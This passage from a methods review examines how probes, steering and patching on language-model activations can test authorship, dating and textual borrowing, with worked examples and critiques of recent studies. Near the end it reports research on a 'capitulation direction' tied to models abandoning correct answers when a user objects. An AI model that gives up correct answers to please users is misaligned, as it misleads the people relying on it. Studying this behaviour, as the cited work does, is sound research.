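r + (1 − r) / 2

With r = 0.33, the direction classifies about 67% of passages correctly. If a researcher scores 100 passages from a novel and the classifications are independent, a majority vote will classify the novel correctly over 99.9% of the time. A little memory can therefore produce a nearly perfect result when whole works are scored.

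Knowing what scholars have written about a text is different from remembering the text. A model that recognises a sentence from *Bleak House* can link it to Dickens because the two names often appear together, and one that recognises a sentence from Titus can link it to Paul because the letter names him as its author. To agree with most specialists, the model would also have to learn from commentaries that they doubt Paul wrote Titus. A direction that separated Titus from Romans might then reflect Titus's reputation rather than its Greek.

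Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* that scholars use knowledge from outside a document, such as what a candidate author believed or could have known. Computer methods typically use only the document and some general linguistic knowledge. Large language models blur this distinction because their training data include the scholars' arguments. Jeong and Rockova asked ChatGPT who wrote *Federalist* No. 52, one of the disputed essays, and got contradictory answers. The model may well have learned arguments from both sides of the dispute.

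There is also slight evidence that models represent such disputes as a topic. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of sparse-autoencoder features, lists one in Llama-3.1-8B labelled "references to the authenticity and origin of biblical texts". However, another language model wrote the label, and the words the feature promotes most strongly include "Peter", "disciples", "Luke" and "Acts", so it may simply be a feature for the New Testament.

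The most direct remedy is to use texts that the model has never seen. Novels generated for the purpose, like those by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are unseen and their authorship is certain, but they provide little evidence about human authors. Unpublished letters and diaries would be better where archives can establish who wrote them. Works by obscure published authors are a compromise. Llama attributed 62% of Corelli's sentences to her after fine-tuning, but almost none of them before. Memory probably does not explain most of that success, although some of the sentences came from novels that had also supplied training sentences.

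Another remedy is to test the model's recall of each passage and discard those it can identify. Hicke and Mimno's totals allow a rough version of this. The original Llama named the author of about 2,709 test sentences. The fine-tuned model got 80% of these right and 52% of the other 5,472. Its success therefore didn't depend entirely on sentences the original model could identify, though these figures include the novels used in training.

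Recall tests may exclude passages whose author the model recognised by style, which would make the remaining test unfairly hard. They may also miss memory that the model doesn't express. The original Llama correctly named Dickens as the author of 268 sentences, but the fine-tuned version failed on half of these. Fine-tuning may have erased some of what the model knew, or the information may have remained in the activations, where a probe could still find it even though it didn't affect the answer.

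Sarfati and colleagues gave models the beginnings of passages and found that the models could not continue long stretches of the novels. That is good evidence against word-for-word memory, but a model can recognise a line from a novel without being able to produce the next one. Excluding a whole work if the model recognises many of its passages would be safer than excluding single passages, but it would leave fewer works to test.

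Training a model only on text from before a certain date, which is also useful for dating tests, can keep it from learning later scholarship but not from memorizing the texts themselves. Stropkay and colleagues avoid both problems for the omitted books by training each model only on one author's other works. But those models are tiny, and a direction that works in them may not work in the large models that researchers want to monitor.

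A date limit would be especially useful for Romain Gary. The training data for a model limited to text from before July 1981 could include novels by Gary and Ajar, along with reviews and interviews that treated them as two people, so what the model had memorised would mostly support the wrong answer. If a direction in that model placed Ajar with Gary and apart from other French novelists of the time, knowledge of the confession could not explain the result.

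## Tests on the date of a text and on copying between texts

Many books carry their date on the title page, so researchers have a large supply of external labels. But spelling changes so much over the centuries that a method can sort texts by age on spelling alone. No published study seems to have built a direction for date and tested it on held-out works that look older or younger than they are. The closest studies steer models towards the language of earlier periods or measure how well models imitate it.

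### A chronology in activations

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, built vectors for past periods of English and Chinese. They divided English into Old (450–1150), Middle (to 1500), Early Modern (to 1700) and Modern, and Chinese into four periods with the same names but different dates. They told a model to answer 15 tasks, such as describing a wedding or explaining an eclipse, first as someone living in a given period and then as a modern person. The difference between the means for the two sets of answers gave one vector per period. These vectors therefore come from the model's imitations rather than from texts of known date. In a second version, the researchers blended the vectors with averages over real texts. They also fitted a smooth curve through the periods so that they could steer the model towards points in between.

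The steering clearly changes what a model writes. When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B how to live a good life, it answered in ordinary modern English. With the Early Modern vector, it wrote "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The researchers also computed vectors from 80% of their historical corpus and measured how well the steered model predicted the other 20%. It generally predicted a period's texts best with that period's vector. But Old English uses letters such as þ that modern English lacks, so a vector that only made those letters more likely would pass this test.

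When An and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the periods formed a curve from Old to Modern in both languages. They take this as evidence that the model represents history as a continuous path. But Middle English is closer to Old English than Modern English is, so a plot of spelling frequencies would probably show the same order.

The results of another test are harder to explain by spelling. The researchers asked steered models for lists of philosophers, inventions and tools, and measured the share that came from after the target period. In the basic version of Qwen2.5-14B, switching from the simple difference of means to a combination of the real texts and the curve reduced this share from 34% to 26%. The same change raised it from 19% to 42% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 26% to 45% in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The curve therefore does not improve results in every model,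 and the scores varied widely between answers.

An and colleagues also tried to separate knowledge of a period from its style. They collected sentences with roughly the same meaning in the language of each period, found the main directions along which their activations differed, and removed those directions from the period vectors. If the vectors worked only through style, this should have stopped them from keeping out later inventions. In the basic Qwen model, the share of items from after the target period barely changed, from 19% to 17%. In Gemma it rose from 28% to 36%. Removing style also increased the share for the oldest period in Qwen. The researchers conclude that current models do not fully separate a text's period from its style.

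This is the study's best control, but it is incomplete. Removing a few main directions may leave much of the style in place, and the paired sentences differ in more than style. For example, the modern "The flowers are blooming" is paired with an Early Modern sentence that adds their abundance and perfume. Using the same 15 tasks for every period keeps the questions on the same topics, but the answers can still differ in topic, since a medieval speaker will mention kings and saints. The study does not appear to have tried texts in modernised spelling, deliberately archaic texts or a random vector of the same length.

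The comparison of Chinese and English is weaker evidence than it looks for An and colleagues' claim that the two languages share one structure for time. When they added the Old English vector to a modern Chinese request for a poem about a snowstorm, the model replied in Old English. A vector that represented only age should have produced classical Chinese, so this one evidently also represents the English language.

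They then looked for the rotation that brought the English period vectors closest to the Chinese ones, and steered Chinese prompts with the rotated vectors. If the vectors in each set have the same lengths and the same angles between them, this rotation turns the English vectors into the Chinese ones, so they would be expected to work on Chinese. A fairer test would fit the rotation on something unrelated to history, such as modern sentences and their translations, and then check whether it also maps the Old English vector to the Old Chinese one.

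### What shuffled labels rule out

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, ran two controls that a dating study could borrow. Their probes concern how far in the future the events in a text lie, not when the text was written. In one set of sentences, a household should put money into savings either "this afternoon" or "in five years". Another set excludes words for time, so the reader has to infer the horizon from the activity, such as paying a utility bill or developing an estate plan. In seven models, the best probes separated short horizons from long ones with about 99% accuracy in both sets.

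For the first control, Gupta and Shenk shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes. A flexible enough probe can fit even meaningless labels on its training data, but it will fail on new sentences. Accuracy averaged between 49% and 51%, which is chance. For the second control, they replaced the probe's direction with a random one, and accuracy averaged between 48% and 53%. The original result therefore did not come from the probe's flexibility or the number of dimensions.

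Neither control rules out a confound. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the horizon, but also with the words "this afternoon". In Gemma2-2B, the probe for sentences with explicit time phrases already reached its highest accuracy at layer 1 of 26, which suggests that it had only learned to recognise the phrases. Similarly, a probe that dated English texts by the letter þ would score well on the real labels and at chance on shuffled ones. A dating study needs the sentences without time words more than the shuffled labels, because the former remove an obvious clue.

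### Models that imitate the nineteenth century

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Their 866 questions come from 187 texts of the period, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. For some questions, the model has to fill a gap in a passage, and for others it has to write what a particular kind of person might have written, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. The researchers avoided famous authors. To check for memorisation, they removed obscure names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to restore them, and none of the 240 attempts was correct.

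One form of the test measures which of several answers a model assigns the highest probability. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1930, did best. It ranked the authentic answer first on 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web text and 10.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Models trained mostly on recent text can score below chance on such questions because some of the wrong answers sound modern, and these models assign them higher probabilities.

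The ranking reversed when the models wrote their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 out of 100 on filling gaps and 71.4 on writing passages. The version of Talkie-1930 trained to follow instructions scored 6.3 and 32.9. Much of the gap-filling difference probably reflects how well each model follows complicated instructions. The models also used the historical context they were given. When the researchers attached the wrong context to each question, GPT-5.4's score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

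The most useful result for a dating test comes from two classifiers that scored the style of these answers. One estimated the date of a passage, and the other estimated whether it was authentic historical prose or written by a language model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 for matching the requested date, with an average error of four years, but only 23.7 for authenticity. The date classifier had learned from genuine books, but it placed a 2026 imitation of 1884 in the 1880s because it was measuring how old the prose looked. The other classifier still detected problems with the prose, and the researchers noticed too many thees and thous in the dialogue and female characters who were too pious.

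Models like Talkie-1930 could also help with the problem of memorised scholarship. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on text from before 1913, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of pre-1918 Polish. The 1913 model could conveniently be tested on *The Diary of a Young Lady of Fashion*, which Magdalen King-Hall made up and which appeared in 1925 as the work of an eighteenth-century girl called Cleone Knox. If a direction in the model placed the diary among modern books, the model could not have learned the answer from reports of the hoax.

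This depends on the training text actually stopping at the cut-off, and later text is hard to keep out. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a Chinese model on 12,262 books that were supposed to predate 1840. Liu dated the first version of the collection by a common rule of thumb, and it turned out to stop, in effect, at 1644 while including some twentieth-century material. Liu re-dated the books, but an audit still found later text. Relative to a modern model, the finished model's surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, so it had clearly been trained on much less about the later period. But none of Liu's tests of the model revealed the contamination found by the audit. A researcher who wants to be sure that a model was not trained on text about a hoax should search the training text for it.

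### Texts that look older or younger than they are

In most collections, old books look old and new books look new, so apparent age and true age cannot be separated. The two differ in archaising works, forgeries and modernised editions. Thackeray's *Henry Esmond*, published in 1852, imitates the prose of the early 1700s. In a modern-spelling edition of a Defoe novel, the mismatch is reversed, because the spelling makes words from the 1720s look newer.

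*Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) explains how much spelling can matter. An atlas of late medieval English records 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and more than 500 of "through". Normalisation replaces such forms with modern spellings, so "vn" and "dexa" in an early *Don Quixote* become "un" and "deja". The words and their order stay the same, so if a direction assigns the normalised text a much later date, the spelling must have caused the change.

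Suppose that Defoe's novels average 2 on a date direction and ordinary novels of the 1850s average 10. If modernising the spelling moves Defoe from 2 to 5, spelling accounts for 3 of the 8 points between the periods. If *Henry Esmond* scores 4, it is only a quarter of the way from Defoe's time to Thackeray's own. Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*, from 1847–48, should score near 10. If it does, the low score for *Esmond* comes from the imitation and not from a general habit of Thackeray's.

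A low score for *Esmond* would show that the direction tracks apparent age, but this would not necessarily be a flaw in the method, because a perfect imitation would contain no evidence of its true date. The researcher should therefore check whether another method can tell archaising novels from genuine ones, as the authenticity classifier in *Chronologic* could for machine imitations. If it can, the text contains evidence that the direction has missed. A direction for apparent age may still be the right one for steering a model into an eighteenth-century style.

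Forgeries are useful for the same reason, if the evidence against them comes from outside the text. William Henry Ireland wrote the play *Vortigern*, passed it off as Shakespeare's in the 1790s and later confessed. The *Donation of Constantine* is less suitable, because Valla's case against it relied partly on its Latin, and a direction could date the text correctly from the same words.

Experts' impressions cannot replace documents when dating a text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that experts often took genuine nineteenth-century prose for the work of a machine. One rejected a passage by Trollope because it seemed to mimic a familiar cadence. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that human readers could distinguish genuine passages from imitations that fooled an automated judge. The results are hard to compare because the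 models and tasks differed, but they give little reason to label a text by how old it feels.

Subject matter can mislead a date direction too. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) distinguishes when someone wrote a document from the period it is about, and removes explicit dates before predicting the year. Removing dates would not be enough for a historical novel, because its swords and carriages also suggest the wrong century. Compilations cause a different problem, because their language may be centuries older than the book. *Shamela* (2016), a study of a large Arabic corpus, dated texts by finding which period's language model predicted them best, and many of its undated texts were compilations. Such works have two correct dates, so a test should leave them out or label each passage separately.

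### Why copying needs two texts

Copying, unlike authorship and date, is a relation between two texts. Shakespeare's *Coriolanus* drew on Thomas North's translation of Plutarch's *Lives*, not on Melville. A model's activations on the play are the same in both comparisons, so a score computed from the play alone can't be right about both. Such a score could at most show that a passage sounds borrowed.

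Scoring each text separately and adding the results does not help. Suppose that *Coriolanus* drew on North, and that Melville's story *Benito Cereno* drew on the memoirs of the sea captain Amasa Delano, as it did. Let f be the score of a possible source and g the score of a possible borrower. The two true pairs together score

f(North) + g(*Coriolanus*) + f(Delano) + g(*Benito Cereno*)

The two false pairs, North with *Benito Cereno* and Delano with *Coriolanus*, contain the same four terms as the two true pairs, so they have the same total. No cut-off can therefore put both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it. A linear probe has this problem if it receives activations from two texts that the model read separately, because it can only add one weighted score from each.

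A score for copying has to combine the two texts in some other way. The dot product does this, but a·b equals b·a, so it is the same whichever text came first. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports a similar limit for mathematical definitions. With two-entry activations, the score a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ does depend on the order. For a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2), it is 3×2 − 1×1 = 5, and swapping the texts gives −5. Alternatively, the model can read both texts in one prompt. The activations on the second text's tokens can then carry information from the first, and a single direction in them could in principle represent "this draws on that".

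Measures of overlap, like the dot product, can't show which of two texts copied the other. Lo and Dembele (2015), in *Probabilistic, Statistical and Algorithmic Aspects of the Similarity of Texts*, compared the Gospels by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of short letter strings that two texts share by the number that occur in either. They obtained 70% for Luke and Matthew, 54% for Luke and Mark, and 49% for Mark and Matthew, where random text of similar length would give about 30%. As they point out, the index is symmetric, so Luke and Matthew would score 70% whichever copied the other. The index also depends on length. If every string in one text also occurs in another text twice as long, the index is only 50%. Mark is the shortest Gospel, which may help to explain why its scores are lower even though most scholars think the other two used it.

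Conditional probabilities seem more promising, because the probability of B given A usually differs from the probability of A given B. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction*, used this difference to identify which of two parallel texts is the translation. They expected a translation to be easier to predict from its original than the reverse, since translators tend to simplify. For whole documents, the method was right for 60 to 81% of human translations and 82 to 96% of machine translations, depending on the model. It is probably the closest we have to a working test of which text came first.

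Applied to copying within one language, the comparison may reveal less than it seems to. If a model assigns the same joint probability to a pair of texts whichever it reads first, then p(A) × p(B|A) = p(B) × p(A|B), and therefore

p(B|A) / p(A|B) = p(B) / p(A)

The right-hand side contains only the probability of each text on its own, so the test would always pick the more predictable text as the copy, even if the two were unrelated. Real models are not so consistent, and some of the inconsistency might carry information about who copied. A researcher would have to show this by comparing the ratio with p(B)/p(A).

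### What systems for finding borrowings achieve

Recent systems for finding quotations and allusions use the texts' dates to decide which one borrowed from the other. In *Loci Similes*, Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues (2026) define a reference as running from a later text to an earlier one, so they sort the Latin writers by date before the search begins. Their benchmark contains 1,490 expert-confirmed references in Latin works. In one, Jerome describes a family's shock by rearranging the words of Virgil's phrase about a voice that sticks in the throat.

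The best method for near-verbatim references was a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare shared words. It ranked about 91,000 segments as possible sources for each passage, and its top ten included, on average, 68% of the true sources. The best neural sentence encoder found 50%. For allusions, which share few words with their source, the figures were 12% and 8%. The comparison somewhat favours word matching, since 275 of the references originally came from a search for shared words. Still, the encoders recovered few of the allusions that word matching missed.

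de la Selle (2026), in *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis*, had more success with biblical references in the Church Fathers. De la Selle adapted a Latin language model to Augustine's *De Trinitate* using only its raw sentences. For sentences that experts had marked as borrowing from the Bible, the adapted model ranked a correct verse first 61% of the time, compared with 42% before the adaptation. It had a correct verse in the top ten 75% of the time. Some of the errors come from the Bible's own repetitions, because a saying may occur in several Gospels while the experts' list names only one of them. The system ranks verses by cosine, so it can't tell a source from a parallel passage that Augustine never used.

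Large language models can read both texts together. In *Beyond Similarity*, Wang, Si and Wang (2026) had twelve models compare the *Analects* of Confucius with the *Book of Han*, a history from the first century CE. Three experts judged the models' 3,489 proposed borrowings and accepted 2,533. The share of correct proposals ranged from 56% to 93%, depending on the model. About a quarter of the accepted pairs shared no three-character string, so a search for such strings would have missed them.

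The experts' list is not fully settled, because they disagreed about many of the candidates. One expert accepted 55% of them and another 99%, and a third decided the disputed cases. Scoring the models against only the stricter expert's judgments lowered every model's precision by 9 to 23 points but hardly changed the ranking. Two earlier scholars who counted the quotations by hand found 237 and 447. Wang and colleagues could not measure how many borrowings all twelve models missed, because the list contains only borrowings that at least one model proposed.

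When two texts share a source, it can look as if one copied the other. In *Investigating Expert-in-the-Loop LLM Discourse Patterns for Ancient Intertextual Analysis*, Umphrey, Roberts and Roberts (2024) gave Claude Opus, an Anthropic model from that year, a passage from 1 Peter and a chapter of Matthew that both use images of stone. The model concluded that 1 Peter drew on Matthew and cited several real similarities. But the lines about stone in 1 Peter are explicit quotations from the Old Testament. Newer models might do better, but any test of copying needs to include pairs of texts that are similar because they share a source.

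### A test with fixed dates

No published study seems to have tested whether a direction in a model's activations tracks which of two texts drew on the other. Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, *Antony and Cleopatra* and *Coriolanus*, first printed in 1623, would be a good place to start. In these plays Shakespeare sometimes followed Thomas North's translation of Plutarch almost word for word, as in the description of Cleopatra's barge. North could not have copied from the plays, because his translation appeared in 1579, when Shakespeare was about 15.

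The researcher would put two passages in one prompt, record activations from the second, and build a direction for whether the second drew on the first. Each pair should appear in both orders, because if the source always came first in training, the direction could detect only whether the second passage resembles the first. The table shows how two simpler detectors would handle the main cases. One returns yes when the second passage is more recent, and the other when the passages are similar.

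| First passage | Second passage | Did the second draw on the first? | Date detector | Similarity detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North on Cleopatra's barge | Shakespeare on the barge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shakespeare on the barge | North on the barge | No | No | Yes |
| North on another subject | Shakespeare on the barge | No | Yes | No |
| Shakespeare on the barge | Perrin's Plutarch on the barge | No | Yes | Yes |

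Each detector makes two mistakes. But a direction that gave a positive result only when the second passage was both newer and similar would get the first three rows right without representing copying. It would get the last row wrong. Bernadotte Perrin translated Plutarch from the Greek in the early twentieth century, so Perrin's version and Shakespeare's share a distant source, although neither came from the other.

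The opposite control is an earlier text on the same subject that the later writer did not use. This control is harder to find. Dates can prove that Shakespeare did not read Perrin, but documents can rarely prove that a writer never read an older book. Researchers could create such cases by having several people retell one story, some from the original and others from an earlier retelling.

The researcher should control separately for age. Modernising the spelling of both passages removes the most obvious clue to their dates, and choosing pairs that are close in date leaves fewer other clues. Robert Greene's *Pandosto* (1588), for example, was published only about two decades before Shakespeare adapted it as *The Winter's Tale*. The researcher should then measure how well the word-matching formula and the two simple detectors do on the same passages.

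The training pairs must come from other authors, such as Delano and Melville. Shakespeare was also a source, for Dryden's *All for Love* (1678) and for Charles and Mary Lamb's *Tales from Shakespeare* (1807). These pairs are useful because they prevent a direction from identifying borrowers by Shakespeare's style. But when the Roman plays are held out, these pairs must stay out of training too.

Each independent pair of source and borrower counts as one trial in this test. The three Roman plays share a source and an author, so they are closer to one trial than to three. Random guessing would put all of five pairs in the right order with a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03, and all of seven pairs with a probability of 1/128, or about 0.008. Seven well-documented pairs by different authors should not be hard to find, so labels are easier to get for this test than for most of the biblical ones.

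### Mark, Matthew and Luke

The Gospels would be a poor test of such a direction, though it could be applied to them. Most scholars agree that Matthew and Luke used Mark, but this gives only two labelled pairs, and both contain Mark. A random ranking of the three Gospels would put Mark first one time in three. Dividing the Gospels into hundreds of parallel passages would not solve this, because a single habit of Mark's writing could determine the result for every passage.

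Savoy's study of Luke and Acts also prints parallel verses that show how little the overlap reveals about which text copied the other. In the first example, Peter, James, John and Andrew privately ask Jesus "when shall these things be?" in Mark. In Matthew, "the disciples" ask in the same words. Matthew may have shortened Mark's list of names, or Mark may have added the names to Matthew's version. Slips such as Matthew's lapse into Mark's title for Herod are better clues. A direction would have to respond to such inconsistencies, which make sense only when the reader compares the two texts.

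A direction meant to identify the source could easily respond to plainness instead. In the pairs with North and Delano, the source is plain prose and the borrower is a polished work of literature. Mark's Greek is plainer than Matthew's or Luke's, so a direction that tracked this difference would identify Mark as the source for a bad reason. The Lambs' *Tales* help test for this error because there the borrower is the plainer and shorter text. A direction that passed on both kinds of pair would not simply be treating the plainer text as the original, which is the mistake most likely to produce the accepted answer for Mark.

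Matthew and Luke would be the most interesting pair to test, but the least useful for checking a direction, because scholars don't agree on how the two texts are related. If Luke copied Matthew, the relationship is like that between North and Shakespeare. If both used the lost source Q, it is like that between Shakespeare and Perrin. A direction that had passed on many pairs of both kinds could offer some evidence about which explanation is right, although its result might instead reflect one side of the argument in the centuries of commentary the model was trained on.

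## What steering and patching experiments add

A direction for authorship, date or copying could pass every test described so far without affecting anything the model writes. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe recovers, researchers change some of the model's activations while it runs and check whether its output changes.

### Activation patching

Adding a steering vector is one such intervention. Another is *activation patching*, which replaces some of the activations for one text with those for another. Suppose a model scores how likely two passages are to share an author, and the first passage comes from *Adam Bede*. A researcher can look for the activations that matter by running the model three times on the second passage:

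1. In the clean run, the model reads a passage from *Middlemarch*, also by Eliot, and gives the pair a score of 0.80. The researcher saves the activations from every layer.
2. In the corrupt run, the model reads a passage from Gaskell's *North and South* instead, and the score is 0.60.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Gaskell passage again, but at one layer the researcher replaces some of its activations with the saved ones. The later layers work from this mixture, and the score is 0.75.

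The usual measure is the share of the lost score that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched score − corrupt score) / (clean score − corrupt score)

Here recovery is 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%, so the replaced activations carry much of the information that separates the two passages. The measure becomes unstable when the clean and corrupt scores are close. If they were 0.61 and 0.60, a patched score of 0.65 would give a recovery of 500%.

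The researcher should replace only some of the activations at a layer, because replacing every token's activation with the one from the *Middlemarch* passage would give the later layers exactly what they received in the clean run. The score would then return to 0.80 whichever layer the researcher chose.

### Recognising the authors of scholarly papers

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* uses probes and patching to explain why some models recognise authors much better than others. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one small pretrained model on passages from scholarly papers, training them to give two passages a high score if they came from different papers by the same team and a low score if they came from different teams. The wrong answers came from the same discipline as the right ones, so subject was a poor guide to authorship.

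The main difference between the copies is how they compare two passages. One averages the token activations in each passage and computes the cosine between the averages. Another uses late interaction, which finds the most similar token in the second passage for each token in the first and adds up these similarities. Averaging can hide differences that late interaction detects. If one passage has the token activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another has (0.5, 0.5) twice, the cosine between their averages is 1, but the cosine between any token in the first and any token in the second is about 0.71.

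In a search for other passages by the same team, the averaging model placed 12.1% of the correct passages in its top twenty results, and the late-interaction model placed 48.5%.

The researchers used linear probes to test whether the late-interaction model represented style better than the averaging model. They probed for nine kinds of feature, including word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words, and found almost no difference. At the best layer, a probe predicted 58.0% of the variation in average word length from the late-interaction model's activations and 57.5% from the averaging model's. For the frequency of "the", the figure was 49.6% for both. An off-the-shelf model not trained on authorship gave nearly the same results.

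From the probe results alone, one would have expected the models to do equally well. But the probes tested for particular habits of style, not authorship itself, so the late-interaction model may have learned something about authors that falls outside the nine categories. Subject matter may also still help a little in this corpus. The off-the-shelf model, trained to match texts by meaning, found 16.7% of the correct passages, more than the averaging model did.

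For the patching experiment, the researchers assembled 148 triplets. Each contains a passage, a second passage by the same team and a third by another team, all roughly 130 tokens long. The table shows how often the models scored the second passage higher than the third.

| Passage by the other team | Triplets | Right, averaging | Right, late interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same discipline, no authors in common | 50 | 45 | 49 |
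| Some authors in common | 50 | 28 | 32 |
| Same discipline as the first passage, while the correct passage is from a different one | 48 | 42 | 46 |

In the last row, the subject matter suggests the wrong team, as in a Gaskell passage about carpenters. Both models did well there, which is good evidence that they had learned more than subject matter. However, all 148 triplets come from ten teams, so they amount to far fewer than 148 independent trials.

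The researchers then patched the triplets that each model had ranked correctly, one layer at a time, and measured how often the patched model still ranked the right passage first. The rate first exceeded 75% at layer 10 in the averaging model and at layer 16 in the late-interaction model. They conclude that averaging makes a model gather its evidence about authorship early, while late interaction lets it keep refining individual tokens for longer. They had predicted this from the mathematics of training, in which averaging spreads each correction equally over all the tokens in a passage, while late interaction corrects only the tokens that matched best.

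This part of the study is harder to interpret than the probe results because the reported numbers don't match the described method. The study says the patch replaces the other team's activations at a layer with those for the correct passage. Replacing all of them would restore the late-interaction model's score at every layer, but the reported share restored fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 in that model's early layers. The actual procedure must have been different. Perhaps it left some activations in place, in which case the layer numbers depend on which ones.

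The difference in retrieval also strengthens the suspicion that averaging, rather than the models, caused Jeong and Rockova's poor results on *The Federalist*.

### Human or AI?

*Represented but misread* examines whether a person or an AI wrote a text, a distinction for which the labels are nearly certain. It uses German chat messages by students, articles by a local journalist and textbook summaries, along with AI-generated versions of each. Six families of open models read the texts and answered "human" or "AI".

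Given one AI text and one human text at random, a typical linear probe on the models' activations ranked the AI text as more AI-like 83% of the time for chats, 97% for newspaper articles and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. After being trained as an assistant, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B ranked only about 18% of the newspaper pairs correctly. A model that ignored the relevant information would score about 50%, so this information was influencing the model's answers in the wrong direction.

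Word frequencies were enough for a simple classifier to rank 89% of the chat pairs correctly, more than the typical probe. In Google's Gemma 3 models, probes trained on the newspaper articles typically ranked 37% of the chat pairs correctly, so features that marked AI writing in the news tended to mark human writing in the chats. A direction can therefore pass a test on held-out articles without being a general direction for AI authorship.

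The steering direction was the mean activation for AI texts minus the mean for human texts, measured at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Shifting an activation along this direction should make the model more inclined to answer "AI". The experiment covered 17 combinations of model, text type and layer, and another eight for different judgments.

Any large enough push to the activations can change a model's answer, so the study compared each direction with 100 control directions. Fifty were chosen at random from the directions along which the activations vary most. The other fifty were differences of means between random halves of the texts in the same class. These are especially useful because they are computed exactly like the real direction, but from two groups of texts that don't differ systematically in authorship.

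The positive control was the direction along which the model's own answers vary. If the method works, steering along this direction should change the answer. It changed the answer more than control directions of the same length did in 21 of the 25 combinations, but in only 16 when each control moved the activations by two standard deviations along its own direction. Where the positive control fails, a failure of the authorship direction shows little.

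In six of the 17 authorship combinations, the authorship direction clearly moved the answer more than the controls did. In all six, steering towards "AI" made the model answer "human" more often, dividing the odds of "AI" by about 1.5 in the weakest case and by about 1,600 in the strongest. Four of the six results form two pairs in which the results differ only in the layer, so the six are weaker evidence than six separate results would be. With 100 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, which is too high to remain significant after a correction for 17 tests.

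There is a further reason not to count these results as independent evidence that the models misread the texts. Suppose the answer depends on the last activation through a linear score, w·h + b. The average score for AI texts minus the average for human texts is then

w·(mean of h over AI texts) − w·(mean of h over human texts) = w·v

where v is the steering vector. Adding v to any activation also changes the score by w·v. If the model already favours "human" for AI texts, steering has to push it the same way. The study makes this point itself, and across all 25 combinations the steering effect and the original difference between the answers had a correlation of 0.91. Steering the tokens of the text itself, or an earlier layer, would have been a more independent test.

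The study's patching experiment was more informative. Fine-tuning on example conversations had made two models worse at answering questions about textbook summaries. The experiment swapped activations between the versions from before and after fine-tuning, either on the summary tokens or on the tokens of the question that followed. From the middle layers onwards, only swaps on the question tokens transferred the change in the answers. By that depth, the versions differed mainly in how they used the summary to answer the question.

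### Good probes and good steering vectors

The earlier two-entry example can show why the best direction for probing need not be the best for steering. The difference between the Eliot and Gaskell means was v = (3, 1). Suppose that, across passages by the same novelist, the first entry has a standard deviation of 3 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear probe gives most weight to the second entry because it varies less. If the variation is normal and the entries are uncorrelated, the probe's direction is (1, 12), and it classifies 87% of passages correctly, compared with 71% for v.

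Steering is a different task. Adding (3, 1) to the average Gaskell activation gives the average Eliot activation. Adding a multiple of (1, 12) mostly changes the second entry and soon produces activations unlike either novelist's.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a series of directions between these two kinds in three models, using truthfulness and sentiment as concepts. The researchers compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Probing worked best with directions that allowed for the variation within each group, while steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions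 steered about equally well.

A probe can also be statistically significant without any detectable effect on behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it keeps the answer. They then removed the direction from the activations throughout the model, an intervention known as ablation:

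h′ = h − (h·u)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1. After the subtraction, h′·u is zero, so the activation no longer has a component along that direction. The table shows the results for the three models tested.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly by the direction | Correct answers abandoned for wrong ones, before ablation | Change after ablation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
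| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions predicted the behaviour better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, but only the strongest had a clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's accuracy, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for the smallest model includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Llama is stronger evidence, because its interval excludes an effect that large.

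*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) provides broader evidence that well-separated groups make better steering vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai used a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. For the original four passages by Eliot and Gaskell, the squared length is 3² + 1² = 10 and the variances add up to 8, so the ratio is 1.25. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the models responded to steering. This doesn't conflict with the truthfulness results, which came from comparing several directions for one concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared different concepts, always using the difference of means.

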